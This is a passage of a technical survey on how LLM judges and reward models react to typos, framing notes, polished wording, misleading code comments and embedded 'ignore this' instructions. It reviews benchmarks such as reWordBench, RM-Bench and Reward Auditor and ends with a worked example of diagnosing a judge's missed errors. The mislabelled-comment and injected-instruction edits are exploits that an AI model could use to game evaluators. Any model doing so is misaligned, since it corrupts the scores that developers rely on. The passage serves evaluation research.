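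Scripts added typos, used informal spellings such as "u" for "you", or removed punctuation and capitals. One version of the informal edit ended sentences with particles from several varieties of English, such as "lah". Another condition combined typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation. At the level the researchers consider realistic, each word of three or more letters had a 30% chance of a typo.

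The table shows the effect of typos at that level. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Judge | Verdicts changed | Bias fabricated | Bias erased | Change in share of responses called biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 | +6.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 | +2.4 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 | +0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 | +0.2 points |

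The paper's headline figure is that noise was up to 120 times as likely to fabricate bias as to erase it. That ratio, for the weakest judge, is 240 divided by 2, and it is unstable because the denominator is so small. When the researchers combined the types of noise and repeated the test with different random errors, Llama's ratio ranged from 68 to infinity; it was infinite when a run erased no bias.

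The number of fabricated findings was much steadier, ranging from 253 to 288 across the four runs. The items come from only 42 questions with different names filled in, but the result didn't depend on a few odd ones. In the original run with combined noise, fabrication exceeded erasure on 41 of the questions and tied on the other.

Typos do shift Llama's verdicts, and the errors don't cancel out. Someone using Llama to compare bias on a tidy website with bias on a messy forum would find about six extra points of bias on the forum from typos alone. The effect has nearly disappeared for GPT-5.4. Its fabrication and erasure were close to equal, and some of its changed verdicts may be ordinary variation between runs of a hosted model.

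Ryu and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because a judge has to weigh the whole response to reach a verdict of "neither", while a single readable fragment can be enough to pick a person. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the typos could fall on names, so a judge may have been matching a garbled name to the most similar option. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They didn't ask people to check that the noisy responses still meant the same thing, and they didn't check whether the judge picked the person the stereotype would target. "Fabricated bias" therefore means only that the judge picked a person, whether or not that choice matched the stereotype.

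Combining the three types of noise increased the number of fabricated findings for every judge except GPT-5.4, for which it fell slightly. Qwen3 8B fabricated 112 findings with typos alone and 178 with all three types. A tester who adds only typos may therefore underestimate how often a weak judge will fabricate findings on real forum posts.

### Notes about the answer

Unlike typos, some of the edits in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, published in July 2026, add a claim about the answer without changing its text. The study covers seven kinds of framing, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version.

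Four of the seven edits use fixed templates to add the name of the model that supposedly wrote the answer, the share of reviewers who liked it, a claim about whether anyone had revised it, or a label for the author's social identity. A language model makes the other three by rewriting the prose to change its length, rewriting it to change its tone, or inserting citations without altering the surrounding sentences. The unfavourable version of the citation edit inserts "citation needed" and a note that no source supports the claims.

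The researchers applied all 14 edits to 4,500 answers and had judges score them from 1 to 10. The table shows the average changes for Llama 3.1 8B, the judge they studied most closely.

| Framing | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Gap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' ratings | −0.46 | −1.56 | 1.10 |
| Author's identity | −0.19 | −0.94 | 0.75 |
| Citations | +0.02 | −0.79 | 0.81 |
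| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 | 0.76 |
| Claimed revision | +0.77 | −0.57 | 1.34 |
| Source model | +0.01 | −0.38 | 0.39 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 | 0.24 |

The paper emphasises that unfavourable framing changed scores more than favourable framing did, as the first two columns show. Unfavourable framing lowered the scores given by all seven judges tested, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. The averages for favourable framing were between +0.02 and +0.24, but they leave out two kinds of favourable framing that lowered Llama's score. With all seven kinds included, Llama's average rise would be about 0.07.

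A note that 96% of reviewers rated an answer highly should not make the answer look worse, yet such notes lowered an answer's score by almost half a point. Another possible explanation is that the judge marks answers down for having any stray note attached, whatever its content. A neutral note, such as one giving the date, would have tested this.

Without that control, the next best option is to compare the favourable version with the unfavourable one, because both have a note. Double rewriting uses the same idea. In the last column, the claim about revision has the largest effect, although the researchers rank reviewers' ratings as the strongest negative bias. An answer with a note saying that someone had carefully revised it scored 1.34 points more than the same answer labelled as raw, unreviewed AI output. UniEval had a similar weakness in 2022, when adding a statement that a summary was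 coherent raised the summary's score.

The wording of the judge's prompt also changed how much framing affected scores. Unfavourable framing lowered an answer's score by 0.36 points when GPT-4.1 was told to be strict, compared with 0.75 when it was told only to be fair. Part of this difference arose because strict scores varied less in general. Asking for written reasoning first did not consistently reduce the penalty.

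The researchers extended their human check from length and tone to four more kinds of framing, leaving out only the source model. The average ratings for every kind of framing and every aspect of quality were between 2.96 and 3.04, where 3 meant equal quality.

This is good evidence that the notes don't change how people rate an answer when they can see both versions. But someone looking at two identical answers side by side can easily tell that the note is the only difference, whereas the judge saw one version at a time. The published averages also don't separate favourable from unfavourable notes, so opposite reactions could have cancelled out. A fairer comparison would have people score single answers, some with a note and some without.

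In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that added framing changes some safety judges' verdicts well above their noise floor but barely affects others.

### Polishing a peer review

*Judging a Review by its Cover* tests whether judge models give a peer review a higher grade when only its wording has been polished. Scientists increasingly use language models to tidy their reviews, and other researchers use judge models to grade them. If polish alone raises the grade, a comparison between human and AI-assisted reviews will favour the AI-assisted ones even when the criticisms are the same.

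The study used 674 human reviews from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and 4,044 language-model rewrites meant to preserve each reviewer's points and recommendations. GPT-5-mini graded every text on 29 measures from four earlier evaluation systems. The researchers left out measures of style, such as clarity, so all 29 were supposed to concern substance.

Scores shifted significantly on 23 of the 29 measures. On RottenReviews, one of the four systems, polishing raised comprehensiveness by 0.38 on a five-point scale and the overall score by 5.6 out of 100. But it lowered every score from another system, ScholarPeer, including analytical depth by 1.19 on a ten-point scale. ScholarPeer compares each review with one written by a person, and the researchers suggest that polishing made the reviews look less like that reference. So polishing usually raises scores, but it can lower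 them, depending on how the measure works.

Polishing raised RottenReviews' general rating of how actionable a review is by 0.29 out of 5, but it changed ReviewEval's similarly named actionability score by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers think that measures based on identifiable content are more robust than those based on a broad impression. That seems right for this pair, but other measures of specific content, such as whether a review includes praise, still shifted.

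Only seven measures passed the equivalence test, and four of those got a different classification when the researchers repeated the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

The margin for passing was also wider for measures whose score changes varied more. ReviewEval's insight count passed with an average change of −0.36, but the changes had a standard deviation of 5.3 insights. A tester could use this count to compare the averages of two large groups of reviews, though it would be a poor way to compare two individual reviews.

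The p-values are probably also too small, because the test treated the six or so rewrites of each review as independent. This matters little for the largest shifts, which are clear from their size alone.

### What each judge was told to grade

Readers also prefer clear layout and careful prose. Whether it is fair to fault a judge for the same preference depends on the judge's instructions.

Layout doesn't affect whether a text is harmful, so a judge answering that yes-or-no question would be at fault if it reliably changed its verdict when a paragraph was indented. The same applies to the judges in Ryu and colleagues' study, whose only task was to identify which person a response pointed to. Typos matter there only if they make the response hard to understand.

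Essay grading is different because a grade for writing can reasonably take presentation into account. After the edit to blank lines, which may remove the gaps between paragraphs, the judges' grades differed from the expected grades by 1.3 points on average, compared with 0.8 for unchanged copies. Some of that difference could be a fair response to an essay that had become harder to read. Extra spaces seem like a worse flaw, but the average error after that edit was only 0.5 points.

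The objection applies most strongly to *Inside the Unfair Judge*. Its prompts specify a scale of 1 to 10 but no criterion, so a score could legitimately reflect tone, sourcing or anything else. The prompts printed in the paper also contain the answer but not the question, although the method section describes a prompt with both. A judge given only an explanation ending in "the answer is (B)" can't determine whether B is correct, so it would be sensible to give some weight to a note that most reviewers disliked the answer.

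But this doesn't justify the whole pattern. The unfavourable change of tone turned one plain explanation into a rant about "wretched, damp moss". Many readers with no particular criterion in mind would mark that down, but the change hardly affected Llama's scores. Labelling the author an extremist lowered scores by almost a point, though the label is irrelevant to where moss grows. Showing the judge the question, asking it to grade only correctness, and running the same edits again would settle how much of the reaction is legitimate.

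The peer-review measures do have named criteria, which makes them easier to assess. If a rewrite softens a sarcastic remark, the review may have become more constructive or more objective, so higher scores on those measures could be partly deserved. The 0.38 rise in comprehensiveness is harder to justify. Two annotators compared each of 50 rewrites with its original, and 94% of their verdicts were that the two would give an author essentially the same feedback. If the rewrites cover the same points as the originals, their comprehensiveness scores shouldn't be higher.

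## How reward models do on these tests

Unlike most judge models, most reward models have no fixed scale, and only the gap between two scores is meaningful. Tests of reward models therefore use pairs of responses to the same prompt and look at the margin between them:

margin = r(better response) − r(worse response)

The tester edits the prompt or both responses, then recalculates the margin. The ranking holds as long as the margin stays positive, even if it shrinks a lot. For example, if the margin falls from 3 points to 0.2, then under the Bradley-Terry model the reward model's probability that the better response is preferred drops from 95% to 55%.

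Rare mistakes also matter more in a reward model, because selecting responses by score makes them common. Suppose 2% of a language model's responses contain some meaningless phrase, and the reward model always scores responses with the phrase above those without it. A tester who looks at one response per prompt will see the phrase 2% of the time. If a developer generates 64 responses per prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, 73% of the kept responses will contain the phrase. Reinforcement learning goes further by training the language model itself to write the phrase more often.

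### Twenty-eight edits and ten reward models

Wu and colleagues made reWordBench by editing RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The best reward models at the time picked the better response on at least 95% of the original prompts. Of the 28 edits, nine "controlled" ones use fixed templates, ten "naturalistic" ones imitate noise such as typos and speech-recognition errors, and nine target code, mathematics or safety.

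The researchers tested ten publicly available models from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were scalar reward models, which give each response a numerical score separately. The other three were generative reward models, which take both responses in one prompt and pick the better one, much as a judge model does. For these, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B".

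The table shows the average fall in accuracy for a selection of the edits, in percentage points, with every model given equal weight.

| Group | Edit | Seven scalar models | Three generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Quotation marks around prompt and responses | 0 | 0 |
| Controlled | Random web link added | 0 | 0 |
| Controlled | Phrases such as "and true is true" added five times | 2 | 1 |
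| Controlled | Better response placed above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 20 | 11 |
| Controlled | Prompt in a common letter-shift cipher (Rot-13) | 27 | 12 |
| Controlled | Prompt in a rarer letter-shift cipher (Rot-2) | 30 | 18 |
| Naturalistic | Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 5 | 4 |
| Naturalistic | One word deleted | 2 | 1 |
| Code | Variables renamed and spaces removed | 5 | 4 |
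| Code | "# bad" after every line of both programs | 1 | 3 |
| Code | "# bad" on the correct program, "# good" on the wrong one | 61 | 56 |
| Code | Each program followed by the other | 55 | 34 |
| Mathematics | Answer formats swapped | 10 | 12 |

Simple clutter hardly affected the models' performance. Typos and deleted words lowered it modestly, and two other naturalistic edits lowered it more. At least seven of the ten models dropped 8 points or more on paraphrased text, though a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some. At least eight dropped 20 points or more when letters were replaced with near-identical ones from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e", which a person would not notice.

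Some of the largest drops may not be faults in the reward models. A reward model that can't decode a cipher can't interpret the user's request, so the two cipher edits partly test decoding. The printed prompt for the rarer cipher also gives the shift as 13 letters instead of two, which probably made decoding harder. Another edit places the better response, with an instruction to ignore it, above the prompt. A reward model could reasonably give a lower score to a response that repeats the ignored text word for word.

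The models' errors on the two code edits with the largest effects are harder to excuse. Comments don't affect what a program does, yet labelling the correct program "bad" and the wrong one "good" pushed eight of the ten models below chance (50%). The smallest scalar model fell from 96% to 10%. Labelling both programs "bad", as a control, changed little on average, so the models were responding to what the comments said about each program, not to the presence of odd comments.

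When each program is followed by the other, the two responses differ only in the order of the programs, and only the first program runs. Seven of the ten models more often gave the higher score to the response with the correct program second. Scalar models usually calculate the score from the network's representation at the last token, which may give the end of the text extra weight, as it did for MAUVE in He and colleagues' tests.

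The averages for scalar models obscure the result for QRM, an 8-billion-parameter model. It was right on only 71% of the unedited pairs, and its accuracy rose by 13 points after the researchers added phrases like "and true is true". That is odd for a model near the top of a leaderboard, and there may have been a problem with how it was run.

After 18 of the 28 edits, the scalar reward model that had been the most accurate lost its lead. Several edits left the rankings mostly intact but still changed the raw scores a great deal, which Wu and colleagues think could make reinforcement learning unstable.

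### An answer format that gave away the winner

The edit to mathematical answers exploits a flaw in RewardBench, where only the correct responses have their final answer in a LaTeX box. An evaluator that always chose the boxed answer would have scored 100% without any mathematical ability.

When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats of the correct and incorrect responses, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar model, fell from just above 95% to 73%. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much the model relied on format. Let f be the share of pairs that the format decides, and a the model's accuracy on the rest. The format always points to the correct response before the swap and to the incorrect one after it.

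accuracy before = f + (1 − f) × a

accuracy after = (1 − f) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives f, which is about 23%. The model's accuracy on the remaining pairs would then be about 94%. A boxed answer probably gets a bonus large enough to reverse the pairs with small margins, rather than the format deciding some pairs entirely and having no influence on the others. The raw scores fit this, because the correct responses lost points after the swap and the incorrect ones gained them.

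A pattern like this, which predicts the label without being the reason for it, is called a dataset artefact. *RRM* (2024) describes how a reward model can learn one in training. If 80% of the winning responses in the training data are longer, the model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The Skywork model can't have learned to prefer boxes from RewardBench unless it trained on those pairs. It probably learned the preference from other data, where careful solutions may also tend to have boxes, and the preference then raised its score on the benchmark.

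Results for other models varied widely. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 fell from 91% to 71%, while InternLM2-20B went from 94% to 95%. So a reward model can rank these solutions well without relying on the box.

### Crossing correctness with style

Swapping formats shows that format matters, but the swapped test is biased too, because the format now favours the wrong response every time. A fuller design tests every combination of correctness and style.

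*RM-Bench* (2024) does this with about 1,330 prompts. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt has three better responses and three worse ones. Each set of three contains a concise version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version in Markdown. The differences in content are subtle. Comparing every better response with every worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Worse response: concise | Worse response: detailed | Worse response: detailed, Markdown |
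|---|---|---|---|
| **Better response: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Better response: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Better response: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

In a hard comparison, the worse response has the more elaborate style. A reward model that scored only style would get 100% on the easy comparisons, 0% on the hard ones and about 50% on the normal ones, where both responses have the same style. A model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three. The normal comparisons therefore work like a damage test, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy measures how much style affects the model's scores.

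*RM-Bench* reports results for nearly 40 reward models. Even the best struggled to do better than chance when style favoured the worse response. An evaluator that ignored style and couldn't detect the errors would also score 50%, so a score near chance indicates a style bias only if the model scores much higher when style favours the better response.

The benchmark also found that models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) did better than scalar reward models. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It still implies a reward for each response, based on how much more probable the response became in training:

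r = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a constant set by the developer. The full formula has another term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a tester compares two responses to the same prompt.

In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward Inconsistency on RLHF*, Shen and colleagues had already tested reward models with edits that change a text's meaning. Wu and colleagues see that work as complementary to theirs because it measures whether a reward model's score changes when it should.

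### Removing or changing the question

All these tests assume that the reward model's score depends on the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so their scores have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, unlike those of most reward models.

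The researchers generated 32 solutions to each question and scored them. They then rescored the same solutions with the question missing, with a question that belonged to a different solution, or with random numbers in place of the original ones. In separate tests, they removed the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

Removing the question changed the scores least. Attaching the wrong question changed them moderately, and changing the numbers had the largest effect of the three, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Cutting the solution down to just its answer also changed the scores a lot. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the question.

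The results support this only in part, because the three edits to the question require different relations. Changing the numbers usually makes a correct solution wrong, so a good reward model should change the solution's score by a large amount. A large change here shows that the reward model does compare the solution with the question.

When the question is missing, there is no clearly correct score. A worked solution normally repeats the quantities it uses, so a teacher could mark most of it without seeing the exercise. A small change in score after the question is removed is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the reward model.

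Pairing a solution with the wrong question is the most telling test, because the solution should then score close to 0, however good its working is. This edit changed the scores less than changing the numbers did, which is a bad sign. A reward model may detect that a 7 in the question has become a 12 in the solution, but have trouble detecting that the solution is for a different problem. However, Xu and colleagues measured only the size of each change, |r − r*|, not its direction. A solution that was already wrong should keep its low score in every condition, so a small average change could partly reflect how many solutions were wrong to begin with.

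Another experiment tested whether removing the question affects which answers a reward model chooses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters picked one. The table gives the average accuracy over four benchmarks when the reward model picked from 16 solutions.

| Input to the reward model | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
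| No reward model (a single solution) | 64.4% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% |
| Solution only | 66.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% |

The reward model chose nearly as well without the question as with it. But it added only 2.1 points at best, so there was little gain to lose by removing the question, and the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance. All 16 solutions were attempts at the same problem, so the reward model never had to reject a good answer to the wrong question, which is when the question matters most.

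### Measuring a loss of confidence

Accuracy changes only when a ranking reverses, so it takes no account of margins that shrink. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for that smaller change. They call a reward model "suitable" for a kind of edit if the edit doesn't systematically lower its confidence in the better response. The test works as follows:

1. For each pair, use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the margin into a confidence, M before the edit and M′ after it.
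2. Subtract to get the loss, ΔM = M − M′. A positive number means that the reward model became less sure of the better response.
3. Calculate t, the average loss divided by its standard error.
4. Run a permutation test. Flip the signs of the losses at random, which amounts to swapping "before" and "after", and calculate t again. Do this B times, and let c be the number of times that the new t is at least as large as the original one.
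5. The p-value is p = (c + 1) / (B + 1).
6. Calculate the effect size e, which is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses.
7. Call the reward model unsuitable only if p is below the significance level and e is above a margin m that the tester has chosen.

Here is an invented example with six pairs.

| Pair | Confidence before | Confidence after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
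| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The reward model ranks all six pairs correctly before and after, so its accuracy stays at 100%, but its confidence falls by 0.117 on average. These drops have a standard deviation of 0.121, so e = 0.96 and t = 0.96 × √6 = 2.36.

Of the 64 possible sign combinations for six losses, only three give a t of 2.36 or more: the original signs, all six positive, and all positive except the 0.07. The exact p-value is therefore 3/64, or 0.047. A tester who drew 999 random flips might find 47 that reach 2.36, which gives p = (47 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.048. The added 1s count the original arrangement and prevent a p-value of zero, which a limited number of random flips can't justify.

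Dividing by the standard deviation makes reward models with different scales comparable, but it hides the size of the loss. If every loss in the table were a tenth as large, e would still be 0.96, even though the average loss would be only one percentage point of confidence, which would hardly matter. *Reward Auditor* defines the margin m as a tolerable fall in confidence but then compares it with e, which is in standard deviations. A tester who uses the method should report the average loss as well.

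To limit false alarms across ten kinds of edit, Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg method so that the limit depends on the group an edit belongs to. With L tests, k of them significant, and a target false alarm share of α, the limit for test i is

α × k / (L × wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the estimated probability that the edit has no real effect. Suppose there are ten tests, four are significant and α is 5%. The ordinary limit is 0.05 × 4/10 = 0.02. If about half of the edits to responses seem to have no effect, w is 0.5 for that group and the limit doubles to 0.04. The test becomes more lenient where real effects are common.

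The paper uses a sign-flip test instead of an ordinary t-test because the losses are often far from normally distributed. This is a sensible precaution, but the paper's comparison of the tests exaggerates the benefit. For one edit, p-values from the t-test had a correlation of −0.02 with those from a Wilcoxon test, while p-values from the sign-flip test had a correlation of 0.97. The t-test and the sign-flip test use the same t statistic, so non-normal losses alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A possible explanation is that the t-test was for changes in either direction and the other two were only for losses.

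### What lowered the confidence of 26 models

Zang and colleagues applied the test to 26 reward models (21 scalar, three generative and two DPO), using pairs from RM-Bench. Five of the ten edits change the prompt and five change the responses. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant loss of confidence after each edit.

| Edit | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
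| Prompt: quotation marks | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt: spaces around punctuation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt: random username added | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt: random web link added | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt: typos | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Responses: synonyms | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Responses: longer version | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Responses: Markdown | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Responses: translated | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Responses: translated, longer, in Markdown | 11 | 1 | 2 |

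On chat, 22 of the 26 models lost confidence after at least one edit. The paper's text says that 21 failed on both edited prompts and edited responses, but its table shows this for only 15. The other seven failed only on edited responses.

The random web link hardly changed accuracy in reWordBench. Of the five scalar models in both studies, none lost more than about 2 points of accuracy in reWordBench, but three lost a significant amount of confidence on chat in *Reward Auditor*. The two studies used different pairs, so the comparison isn't clean, but these results are what one would expect if the link shrinks margins without reversing many of them.

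Zang and colleagues consider synonyms and translation the most serious weaknesses, and suspect that reward models rely more on particular words than on meaning. There are two reasons to doubt this.

The first is the quality of the edits. RM-Bench's worse responses often differ from the better ones by a single subtle error, which a rewriter can easily remove. In the paper's example of a synonym edit, the original calls flæskesteg, which is roast pork, a "roast beef dish", and the edited version corrects this to a dish of roasted pork belly. If this happened to a worse response, the reward model should lose confidence, because the two responses would now be equally accurate. The example of a longer version introduces an error. The 23rd of a month that starts on a Monday is a Tuesday, as the original states, but the edited version gives Wednesday. So two of the five printed examples of edited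 responses change the facts.

The other concerns translation. If a user asks a question in English and both answers are in Chinese, both may be nearly useless to them. The better answer should still win, but a smaller margin would be reasonable. A relation that requires the same confidence is stricter than one that requires only the same ranking, and it may be too strict here.

The paper concludes that reward models are robust in objective domains such as mathematics and code, and brittle in chat and safety. But a reward model that can't tell a right solution from a wrong one has an average confidence near 50%, which no edit can lower much. It would pass all of these tests, as would an evaluator that gives every text a 7. Since *RM-Bench* found that many reward models do badly on its pairs, some of the robustness in mathematics and code may come from models that can't tell right solutions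 from wrong ones. Reporting each model's accuracy alongside the results would make them easier to interpret.

The test also counts only drops in confidence, which hides a pattern in the safety results. RM-Bench has two sets of safety prompts. In one, the better response helps the user, and in the other it refuses. Adding a random username to the prompt lowered the confidence of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a scalar model, on the first set (e = 0.87) and raised it on the second (e = −0.89). The simplest explanation is that the username made this model favour refusals on both sets. The test flags a weakness only on the first set, although the same false reaction probably caused both changes. Testers should therefore report large rises in confidence too.

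### Scalar and generative models

Generative reward models lost less accuracy than scalar ones on most of the difficult edits in reWordBench, as the earlier table shows. But two of the three generative models had 70 billion parameters, while the largest scalar model had 27 billion, so size could explain the difference.

A fairer comparison is between the Skywork scalar model that relied on boxed answers and a generative model called Skywork-Critic. Both are based on Llama 3.1 8B.

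| Edit | Scalar: before → after | Generative: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 95% → 80% |
| Each program followed by the other | 93% → 15% | 97% → 62% |
| "# bad" on the correct program, "# good" on the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 97% → 21% |
| Prompt in Rot-13 | 91% → 66% | 92% → 77% |
| Better response above the prompt | 91% → 82% | 92% → 79% |
| Variables renamed and spaces removed | 93% → 91% | 97% → 88% |

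The generative model did much better when the other program followed each answer, and somewhat better with the cipher and the swapped formats. It did slightly worse on the last two edits, and comments misled it just as easily. Processing both responses together may help it detect that they contain the same two programs in a different order. The comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and their training may have differed in other ways.

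The results in *Reward Auditor* don't favour generative models either. All three generative models lost confidence on chat after at least two kinds of edit, and Qwen3-8B did so after five. Three scalar models and a DPO model were the only ones with no significant losses on chat. Confidence means something slightly different in each family, though. For a generative model, the Bradley-Terry formula reduces to the probability of answering "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". For a DPO model, confidence depends on the constant β. A tester can compare the direction of a change across families, but should be wary of comparing its size.

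### Do the tests predict what happens in training?

Developers mainly want to know whether a reward model that does badly on these tests will train a worse language model. Zang and colleagues tested this most directly. They took five reward models with low risk on the chat tests and five with high risk, and used each to train two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning. One copy trained on clean prompts, while the other trained on edited prompts with instructions that led it to write responses in the edited styles. GPT-5 then compared the two copies' answers, with instructions to ignore style, format and language.

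The riskier the reward model, as measured by its loss of confidence, the less often the copy from the noisy training won (rank correlation −0.881). Measuring risk by the change in accuracy instead gave a correlation of only −0.261, which was not significant.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten models came from the two ends of the range. If all five high-risk models had done worse than all five low-risk ones, but in random order within each group, the correlation would still have been about −0.76. Including models from the middle of the range would probably have weakened the reported correlation.

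The comparison with accuracy is also uneven, because the researchers chose the ten models for their differences in confidence loss, not accuracy. With ten models, a correlation of −0.261 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.5, so the data don't establish that accuracy is a poor predictor.

A more basic limit is that the experiment compares two models trained with the same reward model, so it measures how much noise harms training, not how good the trained models are. A useless reward model would look safe, because it would produce two equally bad models that each win about half the time. The noise in training also came from the same ten edits as the test, and both used RM-Bench's chat data. The result is good evidence that the test predicts trouble with these kinds of noise, but it provides little evidence about which reward model a developer should choose.

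*RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation between reward models' scores on its benchmark and the performance of the language models trained with them. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to give paraphrases similar scores. The second lost less accuracy on reWordBench, and another language model preferred the outputs obtained with it in up to 59% of comparisons. That advantage is modest and comes from a single pair of reward models, and the extra training may have improved the second one in ways that the benchmark's edits didn't measure.

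## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing the evaluator

When an evaluator fails a test, the tester has to find out why before trying to repair the evaluator. A judge model that lacks a fact needs a source, while one that identifies an error but deducts no marks needs a clearer marking scheme. It is best to rule out problems with the test first, since they are easy to check and no change to the evaluator will fix them.

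### Bad edits, noise and rounding

Suppose a travel insurer uses a judge model to grade its help desk's answers for accuracy. The judge receives the customer's question and the answer, but not the policy, and gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. A typical answer reads, "Under section 4 of your policy, you pay the first £100 of any claim for lost luggage." The tester changes one figure in each of 100 answers, for example from £100 to £150, and has the judge score each version once. The altered version scores lower in only 38 cases, so the judge appears to miss 62 errors.

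Two reviewers checked all 100 pairs for invalid cases without seeing the scores. In ten pairs the edit does no harm, for example because the figure appears only in an illustration. Eight of these were apparent misses and two were apparent detections. Removing them leaves a detection rate of 36 of 90, or 40%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 50%. Harmless edits therefore explain only a few of the misses.

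To check for noise, the tester runs every pair four more times and takes the majority result. Four misses become detections and no detections are lost, which leaves 50 misses. These are repeatable, so more runs at the same settings won't remove them.

A coarse scale can hide a judge's reaction to an error. To check for this, the tester now has the judge score each version of the 50 remaining pairs 20 times at temperature 1. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the tolerance for a difference between two averages is 0.25 points. The average falls by more than that in 12 pairs, for example from 4.9 to 4.6, and chance alone would produce about one such fall. The judge reacts to most of these 12 errors, but its most likely score is 5 for both versions. Averaging the scores or using a finer scale would fix this without giving the judge more information.

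### Finding out whether the judge can see the error

That leaves 38 errors with no measurable effect on the score. In a new conversation, the tester asks the judge to list any factual errors in each damaged answer, then in each original. The judge identifies the false figure, for the right reason, in nine of the 38 damaged answers. It complains about something in 21 of them, but also in 17 of the originals, so counting every complaint as a detection would greatly overstate how many errors the judge detects.

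*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether LLM judges noticed that an answer relied on a clause no longer in force. Qwen2.5 14B caught 62% of the faults and a Gemma model caught 76% when any complaint counted, but the figures fell to 33% and 24% when the complaint also had to give the right reason. Deciding what counts as the right reason is hard, and the program that scored the replies agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50.

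The insurer's tester can conclude that the judge can identify nine of the errors, but not that it detected them while scoring, because asking it to find errors may have made it check more carefully. An explanation written with the original score would be better evidence, and judges sometimes identify an error in these explanations without deducting points for it.

The tester makes the error in these nine answers more severe by changing £100 to £1,000 instead of £150. The score now falls for eight of them. The judge probably treats a £50 error as too small for a deduction, so its instructions about deductions need to change.

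**Pointing to the edited span.** For the other 29 answers, the tester points to the figure and asks whether it is correct. The judge marks the false figure wrong in eight answers and the true figure wrong in seven, so pointing to the figure does almost nothing to help it tell the two apart. If it had helped, the tester could have repaired the judge by making it check each claim in turn.

**Supplying a reference.** The tester adds the relevant page of the policy and again asks the judge for a list of errors. The judge names the false figure in 26 of the 29 answers and objects to none of the true ones. The judge had lacked the information it needed, which is a fault in how the insurer set up the check rather than evidence of a weak model.

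*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a real example of the same problem. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources didn't include this information. A judge given only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When it was also given the sources, it identified one that listed a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

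The 62 apparent misses now have these explanations:

| Cause | Errors | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The edit did no harm | 8 | Correct the test |
| Noise | 4 | Repeat the runs |
| The fall was too small for the scale | 12 | Average the scores or use a finer scale |
| The judge could name the error but took nothing off | 9 | Specify the deductions |
| The judge lacked the policy | 26 | Supply it |
| Unexplained | 3 | Collect more cases |

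### Looking for a shortcut

The missing policy explains why the judge couldn't identify 26 of the errors, but not why it gave those answers an average score of 4.6. A judge that can't check an answer could just as easily give it a 3. To find out what is raising the scores, the tester uses a script to change one surface feature at a time.

| Change to the 26 damaged answers | Average score |
|---|---|
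| None | 4.6 |
| Remove bold type | 4.6 |
| Remove "I hope this helps" | 4.5 |
| Remove "Under section 4 of your policy" | 3.7 |
| Replace that phrase with an equally long one that cites nothing | 3.7 |

Removing the citation lowers the correct originals' scores by the same amount. So mentioning a section number adds about 0.9 points, whether or not the figure is right. The last row shows that length isn't the reason. If the tester had removed the bold type and the citation together, the cause would still be uncertain.

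This result doesn't rule out shortcuts other than citations, and it can't reveal features that matter only in combination, such as a citation that earns extra credit when it is in bold. To find those, the tester has to try the combinations, as *RM-Bench* does with correctness and style.

### Better instructions

The easiest repair is to rewrite the judge's instructions. The insurer could state, for example, that any wrong sum of money lowers the score by at least two points. The evidence that such changes work is mixed.

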